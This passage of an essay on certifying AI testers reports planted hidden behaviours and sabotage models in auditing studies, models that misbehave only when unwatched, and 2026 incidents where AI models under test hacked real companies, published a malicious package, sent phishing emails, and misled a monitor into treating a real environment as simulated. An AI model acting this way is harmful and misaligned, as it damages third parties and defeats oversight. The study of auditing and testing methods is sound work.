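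Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a much larger set of 56 flawed models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The researchers planted the behaviours by training some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

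The benchmark's first candidate was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a tool that wrote varied fragments of text for the tested model to continue.

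How the researchers trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. A certifier therefore cannot tell from a planted flaw's description alone how hard it will be to find.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* describes the experiment most similar to the nuclear tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

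The researcher, Sam Bowman, co-wrote the paper and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result may not apply to a typical tester. The saboteurs also did not try to hide what they were doing. Five models are too few to grade anyone. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average, and finding all three saboteurs shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 37%.

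### Could these models grade individuals?

The saboteur experiment does show how much a person can add to an automated agent's work. The agent's own report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and was lost in the averages. Bowman found it by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most worrying. An exam built this way could include the comparison suggested earlier between AI systems working alone and candidates using them. Results for agents alone already exist. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

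Candidates would need the same tools for a fair comparison. On one set of AuditBench models, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the right tool. A mediocre tester with that tool could easily beat a good tester without it. The nuclear industry deals with this by first testing the procedure, sometimes on nearly 100 flaws, and then testing whether each inspector can carry it out. AI testers improvise more, so a certifier might let them use their own tools and list those tools on the certificate.

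AuditBench would need changes before it could serve as an exam. The researchers have published the models and the list of behaviours, and the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Under the same rules, a candidate could name ten of the 14 behaviours without looking at the model and have a 71% chance of including the right one. A certifier would need new behaviours, some models with no planted behaviour, and a penalty for wrong guesses. It could make the new models with the published training methods, but would have to replace them as they leaked.

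The certifier would also have to check that every planted flaw is really there, because otherwise a good tester could lose marks for failing to find one that isn't. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models based on Meta's Llama and found that every one displayed its planted behaviour more than the original model did. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened the smaller AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen, for ones that clearly displayed their hidden behaviours, and used seven.

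Some planted flaws may be too well hidden for an exam. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten known attacks on these models and on five others without the hidden behaviour, and the results for the two groups were indistinguishable. An exam full of such flaws could not separate good testers from bad ones, because almost every candidate would score near zero. A trial with practising testers would let the certifier drop flaws that nobody finds, though the certifier should keep some that only a few people find.

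Time would also be a constraint. Bowman spent an average of 24 minutes on each model. At that pace, testing the forty copies described at the start of this section would take 16 hours, which is within the range of existing practical exams. The automated conversations would add computing costs for each new set of models.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Even a well-made exam of this kind might measure skill at finding planted flaws. Training a model on a single narrow behaviour changes only a small part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerged more diffusely during normal training. A tester could learn to spot the traces of this extra training and still miss a flaw that arose naturally.

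The nuclear industry reduced this problem by using natural flaws. One of its tests uses welds that engineers cut out of reactors in the 1980s, with cracks that had formed while the plants were running. Examiners of AI testers could similarly use flaws that, as far as anyone knows, nobody planted. For example, the Qwen model that Kane and colleagues studied sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, and Google's Gemma model starts to express apparent distress after several exchanges. Earlier researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger the false claims about running code.

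An exam based on these two behaviours would now be too easy for anyone who had read about them, so the certifier would have to find others and keep them secret. The exam would still include only flaws that someone has already found.

Test models can also have natural flaws that the examiner did not intend to include. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models had before training, so a tester may report a genuine problem that is not on the answer sheet. This happened in the saboteur experiment, where one of the benign models, asked to monitor another system, gave a clearly false report. A strict marking scheme would count that finding as a false alarm and penalize the tester. Examiners should try to reproduce any unexpected finding and give credit if they can, even though this makes marking slower and less uniform.

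### When people know there is something to find

People also search differently when they know what they are looking for. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured this in the online experiment with 150 participants mentioned earlier. The participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed the same code, in which the researchers had planted two security flaws. One wrote users' private details to a log file, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some participants received no special instructions, while others learned that the researchers were interested in security.

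Of the 33 people without special instructions, only one found the first flaw (3%) and seven found the second (21%). Of the 41 people the researchers simply asked to focus on security, 19 found the first (46%) and 25 found the second (61%).

The request raised the odds of detection about eightfold, though the paper's abstract describes this as an eightfold rise in probability. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. Across both flaws, people without instructions found the flaw in 8 cases and missed it in 58, while people with instructions found it in 44 and missed it in 38. The odds therefore rose from 0.14 to 1.16, while the probability rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. That is still a very large effect for one short request. Two other groups also received a security checklist and did no better than the group given only the request, so most of the gain probably came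 from simply paying attention to security.

Asking people to look for flaws cannot make up for missing knowledge, however. In an earlier experiment, described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review code and then warned them that it contained a vulnerability. Many of those who had missed it found it on a second look, but 60 people, or 41% of the total, still did not. Participants were much better at finding a flaw that resembled a textbook attack than a similar flaw that did not. An exam made up of famous jailbreaks could likewise overstate how well candidates find less familiar flaws.

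These experiments are a strong reason not to treat an exam result as a detection rate at work. They apply less to AI testers than to software developers, because a client who hires a tester has already asked them to look for flaws. But a tester at the bank may still give up after three days of finding nothing, while an exam candidate has good reason to keep going.

This extra effort may well raise some candidates' scores more than others', so the exam could rank candidates wrongly as well as exaggerate their detection rates. A conscientious tester might find 55% of flaws whether or not there is an exam, while a careless one finds 55% in the exam and 12% on an ordinary job. Both would get the same certificate, and the bank would have no way to tell them apart.

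The testing company could avoid much of this problem by planting flaws in ordinary jobs. With the bank's agreement, it could add one flaw to the copy of the chatbot it gives its testers, telling them only that some jobs include a planted flaw. The tester would have to search as thoroughly as on any other job, and the company would learn whether they found the flaw. The version the bank releases would never contain it. This method would be slow. To show a detection rate above 90%, a tester would have to find the planted flaw in 29 jobs out of 29, which would take more than a year at one job every two weeks.

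## Whether rare, severe failures can validate a credential

Planted flaws show how well testers find what an examiner has hidden, but the bank ultimately wants to know whether hiring certified testers makes a disaster less likely. Comparing how often certified testers' clients and other testers' clients lose customers' money would require no special exam, but severe failures are too rare for this to work, and even a very large count could mislead.

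### How many tests a comparison needs

A tester's mistake leads to a severe failure only if the system contains a serious flaw, the tester misses it, and the flaw then does great harm, for instance because a thief finds it. The figures below are invented and assume a very effective certificate, whose holders miss half as many flaws as other testers.

| | Certified testers | Uncertified testers |
|---|---|---|
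| Engagements in which the system has a serious flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Serious flaws that the tester misses | 20% | 40% |
| Missed flaws that cause severe harm | 2% | 2% |
| Engagements that end in a severe failure | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. In each group they need about

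*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

engagements, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. For 0.02% and 0.04%, this comes to about 118,000. A company that completes 1,000 engagements a year would need 236 years to supply both groups.

For miss rates of 20% and 40%, the same formula gives 79 planted flaws for each group to look for. The two numbers differ so much because an examiner who plants a flaw knows it is there and doesn't have to wait for it to cause harm. In ordinary work, 19 engagements out of 20 have no serious flaw to find, and 98% of missed flaws do no severe harm, so nearly every engagement ends without severe harm, whoever did the testing. The figure of 79 assumes independent results, so four testers looking for twenty flaws each would provide weaker evidence than 79 testers looking for one each.

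A smaller study of severe failures could easily give the wrong result. With 10,000 engagements in each group, researchers should expect two severe failures among certified testers' clients and four among other testers' clients. In about 27% of such studies, the certified group would by chance have at least as many failures as the other group.

If half of all systems had a serious flaw and one in five missed flaws caused severe harm, the failure rates would be a hundred times higher, at 2% and 4%. The study could then be smaller, but would still need about 1,140 engagements per group, 14 times the number of planted flaws.

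### What a clean record shows

A record of no disasters among a tester's clients proves little. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent engagements, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule applies to the exam with 29 planted flaws, where a perfect score rules out a miss rate of roughly 3/29, or 10%.

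A tester who completes 20 engagements a year for 30 years without a disaster has 600 clean engagements. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.5%, 25 times the rate assumed for certified testers. At the rates in the table, 89% of certified testers and 79% of uncertified ones would retire with a clean record.

Pooling many testers' records doesn't help much. To show that certified testers as a group fail severely less than 0.04% of the time, a certifier would need 7,500 engagements in a row without a severe failure. Even if the group's true rate were 0.02%, it would have only a 22% chance of completing that many without one.

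Two papers from 1993 made similar arguments about software whose failure can kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could confirm the tiny failure rates such software needs. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand.

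Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program, assuming the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody can test this assumption either, because joint failures are too rare to observe. The same objection applies to a bank that hires two testers who each miss 20% of flaws and expects them to miss only 4% between them, which is right only if they miss flaws independently of each other.

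In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, then sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it about an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. By this reasoning, 600 engagements without a disaster justify roughly even odds that the next 600 will also pass without one. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built. They thought that combining such evidence would help, but not enough to reach the most extreme reliability targets.

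A certifier's target is much less extreme, at one failure in 5,000 engagements rather than one in a billion hours. But engineers can run software day and night on many machines, whereas each engagement occupies people for days or weeks. The certifier also has to compare two failure rates, which takes more data than showing that a single rate is below a limit.

### Tests that broke into real companies

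In 2026, several AI developers disclosed failures of this rare kind. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents during tests that Irregular, a security company that examines new models for AI developers before release, oversaw. The harm came from the tests themselves, rather than from a product that a tester had wrongly declared safe.

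Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic's model Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour.

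Meta's model Muse Spark also exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed one password and found other login details in public repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

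These cases needed the same three conditions as the failures in the table: someone left a route to the internet open, nobody noticed, and a model used it to do harm. The third was rarely met. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found harm in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of coming across one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

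Irregular built the tests, and its engineers chose the fictional company's name. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it normally checks that such names don't belong to a real company or website, but its check missed the real domain this time. Anthropic supplied the instruction that wrongly ruled out internet access, and did not tell Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepts that either could have caught the problem.

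Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations. Neither Irregular's account nor Anthropic's first report mentions whether the people who set up the tests held any certificates.

### Problems that more data would not fix

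Even if a certifier could collect 118,000 engagements per group, the comparison would be unfair if certified testers got the riskiest jobs, just as certified managers may look worse because they work for larger companies. If 15% of the systems that certified testers examined had a serious flaw, compared with 5% of the others, the certificate would appear to raise the risk of disaster by half. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Assigning jobs at random would, but few banks would accept a randomly chosen tester for their most sensitive system.

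The certifier would also have to know about the failures. By July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for an outside investigation. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few testing companies could afford a search on that scale.

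Even known failures may stay private for a while. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the public learned of it in stages over seven weeks. Google disclosed its case last, after a newspaper had reported it. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) says Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. In August, when only three developers had come forward, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (The Record, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

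The number of failures is also unclear. Irregular regards the disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". Four developers were involved, and Anthropic alone counts four incidents in seven runs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

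Woodward's way of counting is right for measuring harm, since each company that a model broke into had its own losses. For judging testers, the number of independent mistakes matters more. If one engineer's oversight leads to four failures, those four provide little more evidence about engineers in general than one would. The calculation of 118,000 engagements per group assumed that failures were independent. If they came in clusters of four, the study would need about four times as many engagements, or roughly 470,000 per group.

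Finally, the AI models change while the certifier is still counting failures. Anthropic later built a test in which a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, did something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well the test reflects real behaviour. But if the figures are even roughly right, the same mistake by a tester is much less likely to cause harm with a newer model. Testers certified after the newer models came out would then seem more careful than their predecessors, even if they made as many mistakes.

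### What one case can teach an examiner

A single case can still improve an exam by showing that a mistake can lead to disaster. Examiners can then test for that mistake without knowing how often that happens. A job analysis that multiplies importance by frequency might give a low score to checking that a test network is sealed, because the check rarely matters, but the 2026 incidents are a good reason to include it in the exam anyway.

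A certifier could turn these failures into a practical task. Each candidate would receive an AI agent ready to start and a test environment with a note saying that it has no internet access. The note would be wrong, because an open connection would lead to a harmless imitation of the internet, where a company would have the same name as the fictional target. Candidates would pass if they found both problems before starting the agent. In a harder version, the second problem would appear while the agent was running. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was safe last month may not be safe now.

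Candidates could also read transcripts and decide whether the model had reached real systems. This can be hard to judge. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic has published that transcript, so a certifier could use it for practice but would need unpublished ones for the exam.

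The right lesson from a failure is not always obvious, however. Woodward noted that Irregular gave three different explanations for the clash of names: a failure in its checks, a domain so obscure that checks would miss it, and the possibility that a domain appears after engineers have designed a test. An exam question about repeating the name check would address only the third. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. An exam question based on the first explanation would then have needed rewriting.

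Experts also disagree about how much internet access a test should have. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which it had given a model internet access to make the test realistic. The model created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's subsequent changes, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although Irregular argues that some tests need access to be realistic. An exam should therefore not treat "always disconnect the network" as the only correct answer. It could ask candidates what precautions they would take with and without a connection.

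A single case is far weaker evidence of whether a certificate works. Suppose certified testers do half of all jobs, and the tester responsible for a disaster was certified. The chance of that is one in three if the certificate halves the risk of disaster, and one in two if it has no effect. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the certificate has no effect at 60%. If the tester had been uncertified, the chance that the certificate halves the risk would have risen to only 57%. Public debate after a disaster would probably shift much further than that in either case.

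Even this small update would be hard to make in the Irregular cases, because several people at two or more companies could have prevented each incident. One person's certificate might have made no difference if another of them had given that person the wrong information or too little time.

### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Researchers can check an exam against severe outcomes when those outcomes are common, as they have in medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) followed 6,898 newly trained American doctors who treated hospital patients. The study covered about 455,000 hospital stays by people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for those over 65. In 3.5% of the stays, the patient died within seven days.

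Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had a seven-day death rate about 8% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The ratings supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of training had no significant relationship with patient deaths.

The study could detect such a small difference because so many of the patients died. At these death rates, the formula above gives a required sample of about 65,000 stays per group, and a quarter of the study's sample is about 114,000 stays. If a certificate for AI testers also reduced severe failures by 8%, from a starting rate of 0.04%, a study of it would need about 5.9 million engagements per group.

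Medicine also has fewer of the other problems. Hospitals and insurers record nearly every death. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, where a patient's doctor often depends on who is working that day, so the best doctors are less likely to get all the hardest cases. And the human body changes far more slowly than AI systems, which get new versions every few months.

Several of the researchers work for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam and benefits from a favourable result. The study also compared high scorers with low scorers, not certified doctors with uncertified ones, and high scorers may have been better doctors for reasons unrelated to studying for the exam. The reason would not matter to a hospital using the scores to choose whom to hire. For AI testers, the study is encouraging evidence that a professional exam can predict severe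 outcomes, but doctors take their exam after years of supervised practice, in a field where good work is much better understood.

### Substitutes for counting disasters

A certifier of AI testers needs to validate its credential against outcomes that occur more often than disasters. It could count near misses, in which something went wrong but did little harm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described two attacks on its own systems as near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a part of the system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got sensitive information, and responded by investing more in security.

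In AI testing, a near miss might be a run in which a model reaches the internet but attacks nobody. If there were 20 near misses for every severe failure, the near-miss rates in the example would be 0.4% and 0.8%, and a study would need about 5,800 engagements per group instead of 118,000.

The number of near misses depends on what qualifies as one. By Google's reasoning, its case was close to a near miss because Gemini stopped before doing further damage, but the three companies whose systems it entered might disagree. The certifier also learns about near misses mainly from people who admit to them. If testers could lose their certificates over these reports, careless testers would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and honest testers would look worst. A certifier that wants to learn from near misses may therefore have to promise not to punish testers for them, which makes near misses less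 useful for grading individuals.

A blind retest avoids this problem. A second tester examines the same version of the system without seeing the first tester's report, and the certifier compares the results. Suppose the first tester finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, 6 of which the first also found. This suggests that the first tester detected 60% of the flaws and that the system has about 20 in total.

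As with separately written programs, the estimate is too optimistic if both testers have the same blind spots. If the system really has 40 flaws, many of which neither tester knows how to find, the first tester's detection rate is only 30%. The certifier could reduce this risk by choosing a second tester with a different background.

Retesting takes much less work than counting disasters. If 5% of systems have a serious flaw and the second tester finds 70% of these flaws, about 2,300 retests per group would find the 79 flaws needed to compare certified and uncertified testers. Large testing companies could together do this over several years by retesting one job in ten, and they would learn how testers perform on natural flaws in ordinary work.

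Customers, attackers and later testers also find flaws after the first test. For each flaw, the certifier would check whether it existed in the version tested, whether it was within the agreed scope, and whether the first tester had reported it. This costs less than a retest because other people do the searching, but they search some systems much harder than others. If certified testers mostly work on famous chatbots that thousands of people try to break, people will find more of the flaws those testers missed. The certifier would therefore have to compare certified and uncertified testers by the share of later-discovered flaws they had already reported, rather than by the number they missed.

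Anthropic's review is a small example of this method. Its first search found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth because of a mistake in deciding where to look, which a score of 75% would not show. A certifier that recorded the reasons for misses could use them to choose new exam tasks.

All these substitutes depend on the assumption that testers who miss fewer flaws also prevent more disasters. Similar assumptions have failed in medicine. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo and found that patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo.

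In a milder failure, certified testers might miss 20% of serious flaws overall but 40% of the few that could cause a disaster, the same rate as uncertified testers for those few, perhaps because the exam rewarded finding many flaws quickly. A certifier could check for this by asking experts who don't know who tested which system to identify the flaws capable of severe harm, then comparing the two groups on those flaws alone. If only one system in fifty had such a flaw, the number of retests needed would rise to about 5,600 per group.

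## Certifying the person, the team or the firm

Several people usually work on a job, and a retest shows what they missed as a group. At the bank, one tester might write the jailbreaks, another build the software that repeats them, and a third decide which replies are dangerous, all by a deadline their sales manager agreed to. If the retest finds that they missed 40% of the flaws, the certifier has to decide whose certificate that should count against. It may make more sense to judge the team, the firm or the laboratory instead.

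### How much depends on the individual

Suppose detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because of testers' skill, and 15 points because of their time, access, tools and colleagues. If the two sources are unrelated, skill accounts for 10² / (10² + 15²), or 31%, of the variance in results. Even an exam that measured skill perfectly would correlate with results at only √0.31, or about 0.55.

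If a firm cut the 15 points to 5 by giving all its testers similar working conditions, skill would account for 80% of the variation, and the highest possible correlation would rise to 0.89. Rules about working conditions can therefore make personal certificates more informative.

These figures are invented, but the experiments with code reviewers' instructions and AuditBench's tools showed that conditions can matter a great deal.

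Conditions also vary widely in AI red teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part, how many people were involved and how long they worked. Exercises lasted anywhere from less than an hour to weeks, with groups ranging from fewer than a hundred people to a thousand or more. Participants included expert red teamers, specialists in other fields, crowdworkers and members of the public, working alone or in teams. Doing well alone for an hour is therefore weak evidence of how someone would do in a team over a month.

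### A named person in charge

One solution is to make a qualified individual responsible for each job. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does this in its CHECK scheme, under which NCSC-approved companies test the systems of government bodies and critical infrastructure. Each test also needs a CHECK team leader, who has a security clearance and has qualified in testing either infrastructure or web applications. The NCSC has moved towards basing this qualification on professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which take account of experience as well as exam results.

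When the team leader is certified, the client knows whom to hold responsible, and the leader has a personal reason to object if the company allows too little time. But the leader's qualification gives the client little information about the rest of the team. Suppose a leader who finds 80% of flaws works with three juniors who each find 50%, and each of the four tests a quarter of the system. The team finds about 58% of the flaws. If the leader also checks the juniors' work and catches half of what they missed, the team finds about 76%.

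The leader's skill at checking other people's work therefore matters a lot in this example, but an exam in which candidates attack a system alone does not test it. A certifier could test it by giving candidates a working system and a junior tester's notes, and seeing whether they notice what the junior failed to try.

CHECK's two specialisms also fit a chatbot only partly. A leader qualified in web applications should be able to test the bank's login page and the connection between the chatbot and customers' accounts, but that qualification is not evidence that the leader can prompt a language model into making a forbidden transfer.

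The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, sets requirements for the whole team. At least every three years, banks and other firms that regulators select must undergo a threat-led penetration test, an attack on live systems that imitates real criminals. Article 27 requires testers to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming, and to carry professional indemnity insurance. They must also either hold a certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so a tester can satisfy the act without a certificate.

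The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks.

The minimum duration is probably a better safeguard than the minimum experience. Experience predicted job performance poorly in other occupations, whereas a team with three days cannot try most of what it could try in 12 weeks. The insurance requirement may also help, because an insurer that must pay for a tester's mistakes has a reason to ask how the tester works.

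### Certifying a team

The US Defense Department assesses its cyber red teams as units. Under a 2013 manual from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Agency evaluated and certified each team, and US Strategic Command then accredited it to operate on military networks. Teams had to repeat this process every three years. One aim was to ensure a team could attack a live network without damaging it, which an individual exam in an isolated lab cannot establish.

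Team certification covers things that individual exams miss, such as whether members share what they find and whether someone stops a colleague from attacking the wrong machine. It would suit AI testing well, because the person best at finding a jailbreak is rarely the person best at judging an answer about a pathogen. An examiner could give a team a model with several kinds of planted flaws and score the team's joint report.

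The disadvantage of certifying a team is that its members change. If one member in five leaves each year, about half of the people the examiners saw will still be there after three years (0.8³ = 0.51). The team could lose its only biologist and still hold the certificate. A certifier could require a new assessment whenever someone in a key role leaves, but that would give the team a reason to describe few roles as key. A team result is also hard to use in hiring, because a candidate from a certified team may have been its best member or its worst.

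In 2020, the Defense Department's Inspector General published a follow-up audit of how military organisations responded to red teams' findings. The organisations had not consistently fixed the vulnerabilities or recorded the unfixed ones in their plans for corrective action. The audit also found that the department had not worked out what resources its red teams needed. It shows that a certified team can find serious flaws that then go unfixed, but it did not compare certified teams with uncertified ones, so it is not evidence about whether certification improves testing.

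### Licensing or accrediting the firm

Since April 2022, Singapore has required companies and self-employed people who sell penetration testing there to hold a licence under the Cybersecurity Act. The regulator considers whether the applicant and, for a company, its key officers are fit and proper, which covers matters such as honesty and criminal convictions. Selling the service without a licence can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison or both.

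The first draft of the law, in 2017, would also have licensed individual penetration testers employed by companies. The government dropped that part after a public consultation. The law now mainly protects buyers from dishonest sellers. That protection is valuable to a bank, because testers learn how to rob it. But an honest tester with a clean record may still be bad at finding flaws.

CREST, the body whose exam material leaked in the NCC Group affair, accredits firms as well as certifying people. On 28 July 2026, it launched an optional module called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The module accredits firms, not people, for using AI responsibly in their penetration tests. The name could easily mislead a buyer, because the module does not assess whether a firm can find flaws in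 an AI system, and a firm could hold the accreditation without having tested one.

No firm had the accreditation at launch, but ten have since received it: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. Infosecurity Magazine reports no comparison of their results with those of other firms, and it would be early to expect one.

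The module's clearest advantage over a voluntary promise, such as the CREST AI charter that more than 100 organisations signed in June, is that CREST can enforce it. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said the accreditation comes under its existing complaints and discipline processes. A client who discovered that an accredited firm had put confidential data into an unapproved chatbot could therefore complain to CREST. A CREST working group wrote the requirements, and one member firm described them as based on the experience of industry leaders. That probably makes them practical, though firms that help to write the rules have a reason to avoid ones they would fail.

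Accreditation makes the firm accountable for what its staff do, as NCC Group found after the exam leak. This is often fair, because the firm decides how long a job lasts, who works on it and which tools they get. But it also means a tester can do poor work for years while only the firm's reputation is at risk.

A bank that relies only on a firm's accreditation doesn't know which testers it will get. Suppose an accredited firm's testers find 70% of flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their rates follow a normal distribution, about one in six finds fewer than 60%. The firm may use its best people to win the contract and then send others to do the work, so the bank should ask for a contract that names the testers and gives it the right to approve replacements.

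### Accrediting the laboratory

A laboratory is a firm or part of one, but accreditors judge it mainly on whether its results can be trusted. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, authorise staff for particular tasks and monitor their competence. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible and appropriate. Its reports identify who authorised them, but the laboratory is responsible for the results.

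ISO/IEC 19896 adds requirements for the knowledge, skills and experience of individuals who test cryptographic modules (the components that encrypt data) or evaluate the security of IT products. Together, the two standards require competent people and controlled working conditions, which is sensible if the test is well defined.

Parts of AI testing could fit this model now. Suppose two laboratories each run the same attack 400 times on the same version of a chatbot. If the attack's true success rate is 5%, each should usually measure a rate between 3% and 7%. If one reports 5% and the other 12%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and they should check whether they used the same settings and the same definition of success. An organiser could also plant flaws in several models and send the same models to each laboratory to see how many flaws it misses.

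Laboratory accreditation works less well when testers have to invent attacks. A laboratory can describe how it searches and record what it tried without knowing how many flaws remain. Two good laboratories might find quite different flaws in the same chatbot, so different results would not necessarily mean that either had made a mistake. Laboratories might also favour tests that are easy to repeat, because those make it easier to stay accredited. An accreditor should therefore state which kinds of test it has assessed, and not let accreditation for running a fixed set of prompts be taken as evidence of skill at finding new attacks.

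### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a public register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier. According to Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, argued that the industry should not evaluate its own work.

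Under her law, AB 1405, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an AI auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation. Auditors who register must list any relevant certifications or accreditations they hold, but they don't have to hold any, and nobody has to pass an exam. The people an auditor assigns to a job must "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills it requires. This resembles team certification, except that the auditor decides whether its own team is good enough.

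Registered auditors must also describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. This requirement doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claims, and auditors may redact trade secrets. The rules on independence are stricter. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who, while employed by the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

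Each auditor will have to show its registration number on advertisements for these audits. The state's website must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may assume the state has checked the auditor's skill.

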